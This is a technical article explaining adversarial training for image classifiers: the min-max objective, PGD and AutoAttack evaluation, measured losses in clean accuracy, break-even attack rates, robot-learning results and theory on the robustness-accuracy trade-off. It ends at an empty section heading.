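# The costs of adversarial training: accuracy, compute, forgetting and interpretability

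## What adversarial training does

Adversarial training is a method for making machine-learning models, most often neural networks, harder to fool. In ordinary training, a model learns from unaltered examples, each paired with its correct answer. In adversarial training, an attack algorithm first alters each example, within set limits, so that the current model does as badly on it as possible. The model then learns to give the original correct answer for the altered example. Researchers developed the method on image classifiers, and most of the evidence still comes from them, but Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Training*, list uses ranging from malware detection to speech synthesis and language models. *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment* (2026) describes it as the dominant framework for defending models against such attacks.

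### Adversarial examples and the limits on the attacker

An image classifier takes in a picture as a list of numbers, one for each pixel and colour, and returns a score for each possible label. The scores depend on the classifier's weights, the numbers (often millions of them) that training adjusts. In *Adversarial Robustness*, Mądry and Kolter start with a photograph of a pig, which a classifier labels "pig" with 91% confidence. They add a pattern that looks like television static, multiplied by 0.005 so that the picture looks no different, and the classifier now labels it "airliner" with 99% confidence. The altered picture is an adversarial example, an input changed slightly and deliberately so that a model gets it wrong.

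The static is calculated using the classifier itself. Random noise of the same size only occasionally has this effect, and the arithmetic further down shows why.

Defending against slightly changed inputs requires a definition of "slightly". The threat model is the set of changes that the defender assumes an attacker can make. Most of this research defines it by a perturbation budget, ε, which is the largest change allowed, measured in a stated norm (a way of measuring size). The ℓ∞ norm is the largest change to any single pixel value, so an ℓ∞ budget of 8, on the usual scale from 0 to 255, lets the attacker change every value in the picture at once by up to 8 in either direction. The ℓ2 norm is the Euclidean length of the whole change, so large changes to a few pixels leave little of the budget for the others.

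A value of ε has to be read together with its norm and the scale of the pixel values. An ℓ∞ budget of 8 on a scale from 0 to 255 is 8/255, or about 0.031, on a scale from 0 to 1. A colour picture of 32 by 32 pixels holds 3,072 values, so shifting every value by 8/255 produces a change with an ℓ2 norm of about 1.74. The ℓ∞ budget should also not exceed half the range of the pixel values. Beyond that, as Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017) point out in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, an attacker can turn any picture into a uniform grey, which leaves a classifier nothing to identify it by.

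Norms only roughly measure what people fail to notice. Tilting a photograph by a few degrees changes many pixel values by a lot, so it falls outside a small ℓ∞ budget even though it would not confuse a person. Which changes to guard against depends on the application, and a defence against one set of changes does not guarantee protection against others.

### The objective

Training needs a loss, a number that is large when the model gives the correct label a low score. Ordinary training looks for weights that make the average loss small over the training data. Nothing in that average refers to an attacker. Mądry, Belyaeva and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial Examples and Misclassification Attacks*, conclude that the weakness of a standard model (one trained in the ordinary way) should surprise nobody, since its training never aimed at anything else. Adversarial training changes the aim:

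$$\min_{\theta}\ \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim \mathcal{D}}\Big[\max_{\delta\in S} L(\theta,\, x+\delta,\, y)\Big]$$

In this formula, x is the input, y is its correct label, and δ is a change to the input taken from S, the set of changes that the threat model allows. L(θ, x+δ, y) is the loss of a model with weights θ on the changed input, measured against the original label. The maximum is the highest loss that any allowed change can cause on that input. The 𝔼 averages these worst-case losses over 𝒟, the distribution that the inputs come from, or in practice over the training set. The minimum on the far left represents training, which searches for weights that lower this average.

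Because the maximum is inside the average, the attacker can choose a separate change for each picture, and can do so knowing the model's weights. Replacing the maximum with an average over random changes would give ordinary data augmentation, the common practice of training on randomly shifted or cropped copies of the pictures.

This objective is attractive because it covers a class of attacks rather than a single one. If the inner maximum were close to zero on every input, no allowed change to those inputs could fool the model, whatever algorithm the attacker used to find it. But nobody can compute that maximum exactly for a deep network of realistic size, because the loss has many separate peaks as a function of δ. Training instead uses the best change that an attack can find in a reasonable time, so it does not guarantee robustness, and people have to test for it afterwards.

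### One update, step by step

Adversarial training usually uses an attack called projected gradient descent (PGD), which takes several small steps that raise the loss and returns to the allowed set after each one. It is called "descent" because climbing the loss is the same as descending its negative. Mądry and colleagues trained on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of 32-by-32 colour pictures in ten classes, with ε = 8 and seven steps of size 2. With those settings, the attack can move a pixel value of 120 anywhere between 112 and 128.

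1. The attack begins at a random point inside the allowed set. Every value in the picture gets its own random shift of at most 8, and this one lands on, say, 125.
2. The computer runs the shifted picture through the network and works backwards to the input gradient, the derivative of the loss with respect to each input value. For this pixel the derivative comes out positive, so a brighter pixel would raise the loss.
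3. The attack keeps only the sign of the derivative and moves the value by the full step, from 125 to 127. Under an ℓ∞ budget each pixel has an allowance of its own, so there is nothing to save by moving the less influential pixels a shorter way.
4. Projection puts back anything that has left the allowed set. At 127 there is nothing to do. If the next step takes the value to 129, projection sets it to 128. Implementations also keep every value within the range that a real picture can have.
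5. After seven rounds of gradient, step and projection, the attack stops. The network's weights now take one ordinary training step, down the gradient of the loss with respect to the weights, with the attacked picture in place of the original and the original label kept.

The network's weights stay fixed while the attack alters the picture, and are then updated with the altered picture held fixed. In practice, each update uses a batch of pictures. The next time the same picture is used, the attack starts again from a new random point against the updated weights, because the old worst case may be harmless to the updated model. Each step of the attack requires an additional forward and backward pass through the network.

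The update in step 5 treats the worst δ as fixed, although changing the weights also changes which δ is worst. Danskin's theorem, a classic result in optimisation, justifies this when the loss is smooth and there is a single worst δ, because the gradient of the maximum then equals the gradient of the loss at that δ. Deep networks do not meet these conditions. Many of their units have kinks where no derivative exists, and PGD returns a local peak that may not be the highest. Mądry and colleagues concede both points, but argue that the kinks occupy a negligible part of the space and that a step which lowers the loss at a real adversarial example is still progress. They also report that the loss on attacked training inputs fell steadily during training, which is a good practical reason to use the rule but does not prove that it reaches the best weights.

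### Where the two attacks came from

Christian Szegedy and colleagues reported adversarial examples in deep networks in 2013, but their search procedure was too slow to run inside a training loop. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, replaced it with the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), which computes the input gradient once and moves every input value by the full budget ε, giving x + ε·sign(∇ₓL). They trained on an equal mix of the losses on clean and FGSM inputs. In 2017, Mądry and colleagues based training on the min-max objective, replaced the single step with PGD from a random start, and trained only on the attacked inputs. They conjectured that an attacker who uses only gradients will rarely do much better than PGD. To test this, they restarted PGD from 100,000 random points around each of several test images and found that the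 final losses clustered tightly, though they acknowledged that isolated points with higher loss could still exist.

### Why many small weights are a liability

The inner maximum can be solved by hand for a linear classifier. In this invented example, the classifier takes three inputs between 0 and 1 and predicts one of two labels, y = +1 or y = −1. It multiplies each input by its weight, sums the results and adds a constant to get the score w·x + b, then predicts the sign of the score. The margin y(w·x + b), where y is the correct label, is positive when the prediction is right. With weights w = (2, −1, 0.5), constant b = −0.2, input x = (0.5, 0.3, 0.4) and correct label +1, the margin is 1.0 − 0.3 + 0.2 − 0.2 = 0.7, so the classifier gets this input right.

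An attacker with an ℓ∞ budget of ε = 0.25 does the most damage by pushing each input by the full 0.25 against the sign of its weight.

| Weight | Original input | Attacked input | Change in margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.5 | 0.25 | −0.5 |
| −1 | 0.3 | 0.55 | −0.25 |
| 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.15 | −0.125 |

The losses add up to 0.875, the margin falls to −0.175, and the classifier gives the wrong answer. The total is also 0.25 × (2 + 1 + 0.5), the budget times the sum of the absolute weights, and this holds for any linear classifier. Adding δ to the input changes the margin by y(w·δ), which is a sum with one term y·wᵢ·δᵢ for each input. No δᵢ exceeds ε in size, so no term can fall below −ε|wᵢ|. The choice δᵢ = −ε·y·sign(wᵢ) reaches that floor for every input at the same time. The worst-case margin is therefore exactly

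$$y(w\cdot x+b)\;-\;\varepsilon\sum_i |w_i|$$

as long as the limits of the input range do not cut a move short. The sum of absolute weights is the ℓ1 norm of w. FGSM finds this worst case in its single step, because the gradient of a linear score is the same everywhere.

With three inputs, this effect looks harmless. But with 1,000 inputs, each with a weight of 0.01, and a budget of ε = 0.1, each input can shift the score by at most 0.001, and together they can shift it by 1. Random noise that moves each input up or down by 0.1 mostly cancels out, so the typical shift is only about 0.03, roughly thirty times smaller. This is why the pig image is still classified correctly after random noise is added, but not after a computed perturbation.

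Those thousand small weights may be useful on unaltered data. Suppose each input leans towards the correct label by 0.05 on average. Together they give an average margin of 1,000 × 0.01 × 0.05 = 0.5, and because the errors of so many inputs tend to cancel, the classifier could be very accurate. The attack lowers the average margin by 1, to −0.5, because it can move each input further than the input's average lean.

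For logistic regression, the standard way to fit a linear classifier, the loss depends only on the margin and falls as the margin grows, so the inner maximum in adversarial training amounts to putting the reduced margin into the usual loss. Weight on an input that leans by less than ε now reduces the margin by more than it adds, so training tends to remove it. The effect resembles the ℓ1 penalty that statisticians use to keep weights small, but Goodfellow and colleagues stress that an ℓ1 penalty keeps pushing weights down however well the model does, while the pressure from adversarial training fades once the margins are large enough for the loss to flatten out.

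Researchers dispute how far this carries over to deep networks. Goodfellow and colleagues argued that adversarial examples arise because deep networks behave too much like linear models. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) tested this assumption by tracing where a network's output stops being linear along the line from an input to its FGSM version. The two ends lay in different linear regions, and the line crossed more of these regions than a random line did. This is strong evidence against the formula as an exact account of deep networks, and a good reason to recompute the gradient at every step, as PGD does. Many tiny effects can still add up when an attacker aligns them, even if the whole network is not linear.

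### The measurements and the costs

Clean accuracy is the share of unaltered test inputs that a model classifies correctly. Robust accuracy is the share it still classifies correctly under a stated attack and budget. A weak attack misses failures that a better search would find, so measured robust accuracy can overestimate a model's robustness within that budget but never underestimate it. *Robust Deep Prototype Classifiers via Lipschitz Training* (2026) therefore treats FGSM as a bare minimum and PGD as the standard reference attack for ℓ∞ budgets.

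Catastrophic forgetting is a sharp loss of earlier learning when a network is trained on something new. It happens because the new training changes the same weights that held the old learning. A saliency map is a picture of which input pixels most affect a model's output, and people use it to explain individual decisions. Many saliency maps plot the input gradient, which FGSM and PGD also use, so training a network against those attacks is likely to change its saliency maps as well.

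Adversarial training has four main drawbacks: lower clean accuracy, more computation, faster forgetting when the model has to learn something further, and a change in how far people can read and trust explanations of the model. The evidence for them is uneven. The procedure itself requires extra computation, and only the amount is uncertain. *QShield* (2026) treats the loss of clean accuracy as typical, and the debate about that loss is mostly over its cause. In *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy*, Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues (2018) argue that for some data no amount of training examples would remove it. The evidence on forgetting is weaker and depends more on the particular set-up. The change in interpretability may not be a drawback, since Tsipras and colleagues count the changed gradients among the benefits.

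## Deciding whether to train: measuring the gain and the loss

Someone deciding whether to use adversarial training needs to know how much robust accuracy it adds and how much clean accuracy it removes. The gain is harder to measure than it looks, and many published defences have turned out to be far weaker than first believed. The loss is easy to measure, but papers on robust models seldom report a standard model's accuracy for comparison.

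### Testing with AutoAttack

An attack gives only an upper limit on a model's robust accuracy. Finding the exact figure would require a proof, for each test image, that no allowed change fools the model. *RobustBench* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2020) notes that this problem is NP-hard even for single-layer networks, meaning that no known method solves it efficiently in general. Certification methods prove that some of the images are safe, which gives a lower limit, but that limit is often far below the true figure.

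For several years the usual test was PGD. Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, traced its failures to two causes, one of which is its fixed step size. The loss usually levels off after a few steps, so running PGD for longer may not make it much stronger. Their replacement, Auto-PGD, starts with steps of 2ε and checks its progress at set points. If fewer than three quarters of the recent steps raised the loss, or if the best loss has stopped improving, it halves the step size and resumes from the best point so far.

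The second cause is the loss that PGD climbs. This is normally the cross-entropy, −log p_y, where p_y is the probability that the model gives to the correct label. The model calculates its probabilities from the scores z for each label, and the input gradient of the cross-entropy is

$$\nabla_x \mathrm{CE} = (p_y-1)\,\nabla_x z_y+\sum_{i\neq y}p_i\,\nabla_x z_i$$

If the model is almost certain of the correct label, then p_y − 1 and all the other p_i are close to zero, and so is the gradient. Suppose a model with three labels gives the correct one a score of 5 and the others 3 and 1. Its p_y is about 0.87, which leaves a usable gradient. Multiplying every score by 100 keeps the ranking of the labels the same on every input, so the model makes the same predictions and is exactly as robust as before. But the probability of the second label is now about e⁻²⁰⁰, which 32-bit arithmetic rounds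 to zero. The gradient becomes exactly zero, so PGD has no direction to move in.

Croce and Hein therefore added a loss that ignores the scale of the scores:

$$\mathrm{DLR}=-\frac{z_y-\max_{i\neq y}z_i}{z_{(1)}-z_{(3)}}$$

Here z₍₁₎ and z₍₃₎ are the largest and third-largest scores. In the example, the loss is −(5 − 3)/(5 − 1) = −0.5, with or without the factor of 100. The loss is positive only when the model misclassifies the input.

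Croce and Hein combined these parts into AutoAttack, a test that runs four attacks. Two are versions of Auto-PGD, one using cross-entropy and the other a variant of the new loss that targets nine wrong labels in turn. The third, FAB, looks for the smallest change that alters the prediction. The fourth, Square Attack, searches at random without using gradients and queries the model up to 5,000 times per image. An image counts towards robust accuracy only if the model still classifies it correctly under all four attacks. The tester has no settings to tune, which matters because the people who proposed a defence have usually been the ones testing it.

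Croce and Hein ran AutoAttack on 49 published models without random components. It gave a lower robust accuracy than the original paper in every case but one, where it came within 0.03 points. Robust accuracy fell by more than 10 points for 13 models, and by more than 30 for eight. Adversarial training mostly did well. The robust accuracy of the CIFAR-10 model that Mądry and colleagues released fell from a reported 47.04% to 44.04%, and several later defences reported to be more robust than that model turned out to be less so.

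### Gradient masking and adapted attacks

One common cause of misleading results is gradient masking, in which a model blocks the attack's gradients without being robust. The model with oversized scores is a simple example. Croce and Hein found a real one in a published CIFAR-10 model, whose accuracy was 81.30% on clean images and 79.67% under Auto-PGD with the cross-entropy loss, but only 40.22% under the full AutoAttack. Almost all the entries in its input gradient were exactly zero, and ordinary PGD became much more effective when they divided the model's scores by a constant. Another model's accuracy was 89.48% under the cross-entropy attack and 0% under the attack with the new loss.

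These cases suggest counting the zeros in a model's input gradient and comparing results under different losses, since a large disagreement means that at least one attack is failing. It is also suspicious if PGD works best with a huge step such as 2ε, which Croce and Hein saw mainly in models that mask their gradients. Testers can also raise the budget ε. Once it is large enough to turn any picture grey, accuracy should drop to the level of guessing, and if it stays higher, the attack is at fault.

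Perhaps the clearest sign that a model's robust accuracy has been overestimated is that a black-box attack, which uses only the model's outputs, does better than attacks that use its gradients. Gradient attacks have more information, so they should be stronger. Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues describe a model with a reported robust accuracy of 52.4%. Square Attack, which is a black-box attack, lowered the accuracy by over 10 points more than the gradient attacks that ran before it, and AutoAttack as a whole brought it down to 18.50%. When they ran Square Attack with 30 restarts instead of once, accuracy fell to 7.40%. AutoAttack now prints a warning whenever Square Attack reduces the robust accuracy measured by the gradient attacks by more than 0.2 points.

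An adaptive attack is one designed or adjusted for a particular defence. In 2019, Nicholas Carlini and colleagues published a checklist that includes using adaptive attacks, trying several different kinds of attack, and showing that each attack has converged. *Reducing information dependency does not cause training data privacy* (2026) links AutoAttack's popularity to this advice. But adapting an attack takes skill and time, and Croce and Hein found that evaluations could be wrong even when researchers tried to follow the checklist.

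RobustBench, a public leaderboard that Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues launched in 2020, avoids part of the problem by excluding models whose input gradients are generally zero, models with random components, and models that run an optimisation loop each time they classify an input. These features tend to make standard attacks fail without adding much real robustness. Excluding these models makes the rankings more reliable, but anyone who wants to use such a defence will have to find an adaptive attack elsewhere. For the models it accepts, RobustBench fixes the budget, runs AutoAttack independently of the model's developers, and lists the lowest robust accuracy that any known attack has achieved.

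That extra column has changed the top rankings. *MeanSparse* (2024) adds a step to a network after adversarial training to suppress small variations of the internal features around their mean. Adding it to the leading CIFAR-10 network appeared to raise robust accuracy from 73.71% to 75.28%, but an adaptive attack that calculated gradients using a smooth substitute for the step cut the figure to 73.10%. In April 2026, RobustBench therefore ranked the unmodified network first, with 93.68% clean accuracy. On CIFAR-100, a similar collection with 100 classes, the adaptive attack also cut the modified network's robust accuracy, from 44.78% to 42.25%, and the unmodified network leads with 42.66%. These robust accuracies are all upper limits, and differences of half a point between them mean little.

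*Is RobustBench/AutoAttack a suitable Benchmark for Adversarial Robustness?* (2021) argues that AutoAttack is too hard a test. It reports that simple detectors catch nearly all of AutoAttack's images at ε = 8/255, so the attacks would rarely succeed in practice. This is a fair point if a system runs a detector and attackers ignore it. But an attacker who knows about the detector can try to fool it too, and Carlini and David Wagner bypassed ten detection methods in 2017. AutoAttack still seems the right minimum test for judging the classifier itself.

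### The loss of clean accuracy

A robust model's clean accuracy means little unless it is compared with a standard model's. If a robust model scores 84%, adversarial training may have lowered its clean accuracy by two points or by ten. Bunzel (2026) calculated this difference in *VanillaBench* for 186 RobustBench models across four tracks (combinations of dataset and budget). The ImageNet track uses photographs in 1,000 classes and a smaller ℓ∞ budget of 4/255.

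Bunzel used several baselines. Some came from the public rankings of standard models on Papers with Code: the best model, the median, the median of the top ten, and the best model available by the year the robust model appeared. Another was a standard model with the same architecture (the layout and size of the network), or with a similar architecture if nobody had published a figure for the same one. The gaps below are averages in percentage points.

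| Track | Models | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy | Gap to best standard model | Gap to matched architecture | Exact matches only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ℓ∞ 8/255 | 98 | 87.49% | 53.44% | −12.01 | −7.59 | −7.92 |
| CIFAR-10, ℓ2 0.5 | 20 | 91.79% | 76.36% | −7.71 | −3.50 | −4.04 |
| CIFAR-100, ℓ∞ 8/255 | 38 | 66.61% | 32.12% | −29.47 | −17.47 | −13.96 |
| ImageNet, ℓ∞ 4/255 | 30 | 73.12% | 46.69% | −17.88 | −8.52 | −8.52 |

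The gap to the best standard model is the accuracy a buyer would give up by choosing the adversarially trained model. The matched gap better isolates the effect of adversarial training, which tends to remove features that help on clean images but that an attacker can reverse. Both gaps are substantial and much larger on CIFAR-100 than on CIFAR-10.

The averages include some old and weak models. Average clean accuracy on the ImageNet track rose from 62.56% for models published in 2019 to 77.35% for those from 2024. The most robust CIFAR-10 model in Bunzel's data, the MeanSparse network before the adaptive attack, has 93.6% clean and 75.28% robust accuracy. Its clean accuracy is 5.9 points below the 99.50% of the best standard model, which has a different architecture. The loss would be 2.4 points if measured against the 96.0% that Bunzel lists for a standard network of a related but smaller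 design.

The matched gaps are approximate, although they are reported to two decimal places. Bunzel found matches for 184 models, but 94 of the matches are proxies, such as a standard WideResNet-40-8 for the much larger WideResNet-70-16. Only 10 of the 38 CIFAR-100 models have an exact match, so the difference between −17.47 and −13.96 may come from which models remain. The matching also controls only for architecture. The standard accuracies come from various papers and code collections, and about a quarter of the robust CIFAR models used additional training data, which tends to raise their clean accuracy and hide some of the accuracy lost to adversarial training.

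Some figure captions in *VanillaBench* contradict its tables. One caption gives the highest clean accuracy on the CIFAR-10 ℓ∞ track as 64%, but the average in the tables is 87.49%, so the tables are the safer source. The data also stop at models from 2024, though the top CIFAR-10 entries on RobustBench in April 2026 were still from that year.

Clean accuracy doesn't capture every effect of adversarial training. Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues found that most ℓ∞-robust CIFAR-10 models are underconfident, meaning they are right more often than their stated probabilities imply. The average error in those probabilities was 21%, against 4% for a standard model. Rescaling the scores after training removed much but not all of the difference. Many robust models were also worse at detecting pictures from outside the training data. But robust models tended to do better on pictures with ordinary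 corruption, which is a benefit even without an attack.

### How common attacks must be

Whether the gain is worth the loss depends on how often attackers turn up. Suppose they alter a share q of the inputs and the rest arrive clean. Let L be the points of clean accuracy that training costs and G the points of robust accuracy that it adds. Across all inputs, the standard model gains (1 − q)L from the clean ones and the robust model gains qG from the attacked ones. The two models make equally many mistakes when these amounts are equal:

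$$(1-q)L=qG\quad\Longrightarrow\quad q=\frac{L}{L+G}$$

If attacks exceed this break-even share, the robust model makes fewer mistakes overall. The percentages below are calculated from Bunzel's and RobustBench's figures, and nobody has measured them in a working system.

For the most robust CIFAR-10 model in *VanillaBench*, L = 5.9 and G = 75.28, so the break-even share is 5.9/81.18, or about 7%. Using the adaptive attack's 73.10% instead hardly changes it. For the average CIFAR-100 model, with the matched gap, L = 17.47 and G = 32.12, so the share is 17.47/49.59, or about 35%. Comparing the current CIFAR-100 leader with the best standard model, as in the CIFAR-10 case, still gives about 33%, so the large difference between the two shares is not due to using averages and similar architectures for CIFAR-100. For the average models on the CIFAR-10 ℓ∞ and ImageNet tracks, the shares are about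 12% and 15%.

The calculation assumes that the standard model gets every attacked input wrong. This is nearly true for many standard networks at these budgets, but an attacker who cannot see the model's weights may fool the model much less often than AutoAttack does. G would then be smaller and the break-even share higher.

It also assumes that all mistakes are equally bad. If a mistake under attack is c times as bad as an ordinary one, the break-even share becomes L/(L + cG). With c = 10, it falls from 7% to about 0.8% in the CIFAR-10 case and from 35% to about 5% in the CIFAR-100 case. A company that filters banned images might reasonably choose a large c, because the people attacking its filter are the ones it most wants to stop. For a photo-sorting app, a mistake on an attacked picture is probably no worse than any other, and attacks are likely to be rare.

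The last assumption is that attackers stay within ε, but they have no reason to respect a limit the defender chose. G could shrink to almost nothing if they use larger changes or a different kind of change. They can also choose which inputs to attack. A robust accuracy of 75% means that about a quarter of the test images fail under attack, so an attacker who can try different images would need about four attempts on average. Robust accuracy is therefore a better guide to the damage from attacks on arbitrary inputs than to the chance of stopping one persistent attacker.

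### Robot learning

Robots are a useful test of this trade-off because a small loss of accuracy can make the whole robot fail. In *Adversarial Training is Not Ready for Robot Learning*, Lechner, Hasani and colleagues (2021) built a wheeled robot that follows a human operator at a distance of about one metre. One network detects the gestures that switch following on and off in camera images. A second uses readings from a LiDAR, a laser distance sensor, to select one of seven movements.

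They adapted a pretrained image network to the gestures using 1,825 pictures, with FGSM as the training attack. Clean accuracy on held-out pictures was 98.4% with ordinary training (ε = 0), 92.8% with ε = 1 and 71.9% with ε = 2, with ε measured on the 0 to 255 pixel scale. They then ran the robot through seven scenarios, including one in direct sunlight and one with an operator in a surgical mask, and counted the misread gestures that wrongly switched it on or off. There were 2 errors with ordinary training, 2 with ε = 1 and 18 with ε = 2.

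For the LiDAR network they used a stricter method related to adversarial training, which they call safety-domain training. It replaces the small neighbourhood around each training example with a larger region of inputs, in this case readings that show an obstacle within 20 centimetres, and certifies that the network never chooses a forward movement there. The robot completed all seven scenarios with ordinary training, but only five, four and none under increasingly strict versions of the safety rule. However, an attack could make the ordinary network drive the robot forward with a large object 10 centimetres ahead, and the certified networks were immune.

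Lechner, Hasani and colleagues concluded that adversarial training was not ready for robots, and their later paper describes the result as a net loss. But none of their scenarios contained an attacker, so q in the break-even formula was zero and any loss of accuracy was a net loss. The gesture experiment was also a poor trial of the method. They retrained only the last few layers of the network. At ε = 2 it lost accuracy without becoming robust, classifying just 32.5% of the attacked training pictures correctly, about the same as guessing among three gestures.

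In *Revisiting the Adversarial Robustness-Accuracy Tradeoff in Robot Learning*, Lechner, Amini and colleagues (2022) tested adversarial training under more favorable conditions. They tested 456 models on three tasks, adding larger networks, vision transformers (which process a picture as a sequence of patches), smoother activation functions, stronger weight decay and adversarial weight perturbation, which disturbs the network's weights as well as the input during training.

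In the driving task, a network steered a simulated car from camera images, and the researchers counted how often the car left the road. Each model drove 200 runs in the summer and winter conditions it had trained on and 200 in autumn and at night, which were new to it. Most models with ordinary training completed all 200 familiar runs without a crash. None of the models trained with large attack budgets could drive safely, although the larger network and the vision transformer did better than the rest. Adversarial training also made driving worse in the new conditions, especially in autumn, so the better results on corrupted CIFAR-10 pictures may not carry over to other changes in the input.

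The LiDAR results improved only slightly. Making the network about 16 times larger brought accuracy under the mildest safety rule to 78.7%, compared with 85.2% for ordinary training at the same size. The estimated minimum for acceptable driving, based on the earlier tests with the physical robot, was about 80%, and no certified network reached it.

According to the paper's abstract, the loss of clean accuracy still outweighs the improved robustness "by an order of magnitude". The paper's gesture results do not fit that claim. The best standard model, a small vision transformer, had 94.1% clean accuracy on newly collected pictures and 0.8% robust accuracy at ε = 8 on the validation pictures. A large vision transformer with adversarial weight perturbation had 88.9% clean accuracy and 89.7% robust accuracy on the same tests. Losing about 5 points to gain about 89 would put the break-even share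 at 5 or 6%. The introduction compares the loss from adversarial training with the few points that the newer techniques recover, which is a much weaker claim and easier to defend. The 89.7% may be too high, since it was measured with an iterated version of FGSM and AutoAttack was not run.

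## Setting the perturbation budget and the loss weight

How much clean accuracy a model loses in adversarial training depends largely on the perturbation budget, ε, and on β, a weight in the training loss that sets how much robustness counts relative to clean accuracy. Small changes to these settings can have a large effect, as when ε rose from 1 to 2 in the gesture experiment.

Researchers disagree about why adversarial training lowers accuracy. If the data make the drop unavoidable, practitioners can only choose how much of it to accept, but if the training method causes it, a better method could recover some of the lost accuracy.

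### A problem where robustness must cost accuracy

Tsipras and colleagues built an artificial problem in which the loss of accuracy is unavoidable. The label y is +1 or −1 with equal probability. The first input feature, x₁, equals y 95% of the time and −y otherwise. Every other feature is drawn from a Gaussian with mean ηy and standard deviation 1, where η is small, so each of these weak features is only slightly correlated with the label.

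Suppose there are 10,000 weak features and η = 0.03. Each one alone predicts the label correctly about 51% of the time. But their average has a standard deviation of 1/√10,000 = 0.01, so its mean of 0.03 is three standard deviations from zero on the correct side. The sign of the average is right 99.9% of the time, more often than x₁ is, so a standard model will rely on the average.

An attacker with an ℓ∞ budget of ε can shift every weak feature against the label at once, which lowers the mean of their average from 0.03 to 0.03 − ε. The same shift barely affects x₁, which is always +1 or −1.

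| ε | Accuracy using the weak features | Accuracy using x₁ alone |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 99.9% | 95% |
| 0.01 | 97.7% | 95% |
| 0.02 | 84.1% | 95% |
| 0.03 | 50% | 95% |
| 0.06 | 0.1% | 95% |

Of these two classifiers, the one using the weak features is more robust up to a budget of about 0.014. Above that, the one using x₁ is more robust, but switching to it lowers clean accuracy from 99.9% to 95%. So the loss in clean accuracy depends on which useful features the budget is large enough to spoil.

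A cleverer classifier could combine x₁ with the weak features, but Tsipras and colleagues proved a limit that covers every classifier. Let p be the reliability of x₁, here 0.95. If ε is at least 2η and clean accuracy is at least 1 − δ, then

$$\text{robust accuracy}\;\le\;\frac{p}{1-p}\,\delta$$

A classifier with 99% clean accuracy has δ = 0.01, so its robust accuracy is at most 0.95 × 0.01/0.05 = 19%. The limit rises to 76% at 96% clean accuracy and to 95% at 95% clean accuracy. The classifier that uses only x₁ reaches this last limit.

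The factor of 19 comes from inputs that look identical but have different labels. When ε = 2η, the attacker can make the weak features look exactly as they would for the opposite label. Suppose x₁ is +1 and the weak features lean towards −1. In clean data, this is an input labelled −1 whose x₁ is wrong, which is true of 5% of the inputs with that label. In attacked data, it can be an input labelled +1 whose x₁ is right, which is true of 95% of them. The classifier must give both inputs the same prediction. If it predicts the label that matches x₁, it gets 19 attacked inputs right for every clean one it gets wrong, so each point of clean accuracy lost adds at most 19 points of robust accuracy.

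Tsipras and colleagues found a similar pattern in linear classifiers trained on the handwritten digits of MNIST. The standard classifier gave weight even to pixels weakly correlated with the label, while the robust one gave those pixels none. Ordinary training also produced a robust classifier when they used only the more strongly correlated pixels. These results support their explanation for linear models, but they don't show that the same trade-off is unavoidable for deep networks trained on photographs.

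### The case against an unavoidable loss

Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020), in *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness*, argue that accuracy and robustness don't have to conflict when classes are far enough apart. Suppose every possible cat picture differs from every possible dog picture by at least 2r. A classifier could measure an input's distance to each class and choose the nearer one. A cat picture is at distance 0 from the cats and at least 2r from the dogs. After a change smaller than r, it is still less than r from the cats and more than r from the dogs, so the classifier gives the same answer. This classifier is therefore perfectly accurate and robust to any perturbation budget below r.

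Yang and colleagues then measured distances in real datasets, using the ℓ∞ norm and pixel values from 0 to 1. The closest two CIFAR-10 training images with different labels are 0.212 apart, well over twice the usual budget of 0.031. In SVHN, a dataset of house-number photos, the smallest distance is 0.094 after excluding three faulty examples out of 73,257. Tsipras and colleagues' constructed problem has no such gap between classes, because x₁ sometimes disagrees with the label and Gaussian features can take any value.

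This argument is a good reply to the claim that the loss is inherent in image classification, but it offers little help in avoiding the loss. Its classifier needs every possible picture in each class. With only the training pictures, it becomes a nearest-neighbour search on raw pixels, which works badly on photographs. *Intriguing Properties of Robust Classification* (2024) also distinguishes between whether a robust classifier exists and whether it can be learned. It constructs problems where a perfectly robust classifier exists and ordinary learning easily reaches perfect clean accuracy, and argues that even then the robust classifier may not be learnable.

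Yang and colleagues fault current training methods, partly for generalising poorly from training images to new ones. Their adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network classified 99.84% of clean training images correctly but 83.51% of clean test images. Under attack, its accuracy was about 93% on training images and 44% on test images. With ordinary training, the gap on clean images was only 6 points.

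They narrowed these gaps with dropout, a common technique that switches off random parts of the network during training. With a loss function called TRADES (explained below), dropout raised clean accuracy on SVHN from 91.85% to 94.10% and robust accuracy under PGD from 54.37% to 62.41%. The gains on CIFAR-10 were smaller, and robust accuracy there fell slightly with plain adversarial training. But if such a simple change can raise both accuracies, at least part of the usual drop in accuracy must be avoidable.

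Morris, Murray and Stinson (2026), in *On the Tradeoff Between Robustness and Geometric Accuracy in Adversarial Training*, compare two ideal classifiers for problems with two labels. The Bayes classifier makes the fewest clean errors that the data distribution allows, and the other classifier minimises the adversarial objective exactly. Each divides the input space into two regions, which can have any shape. Under certain conditions on the data, the Hausdorff distance between the two classifiers' regions is at most a constant times √ε, or a constant times ε if the Bayes boundary is smooth. This distance is roughly the farthest that any point in one region lies from the other region.

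So a small budget moves the ideal boundary only a little. The number of extra errors also depends on how many inputs lie in the strip between the two boundaries, so this doesn't directly limit the clean error rate. Morris and colleagues describe the earlier theorem as a result about linear classifiers, but it covers any classifier. The two results are still compatible, because the new one requires smoothly varying densities, which rules out a feature like x₁ that takes only two values, and its constants depend on the data.

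The theorem also has a version for finite training data, but it requires on the order of ε^(−Cd) examples, where d is the number of input values and C is between 1.5 and 3. For CIFAR-10, with d = 3,072 and ε = 0.031, even the smallest C gives a number with about 7,000 digits. The theorem therefore provides evidence about ideal classifiers but little guidance for a network trained on 50,000 pictures.

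### What robust models fail to learn

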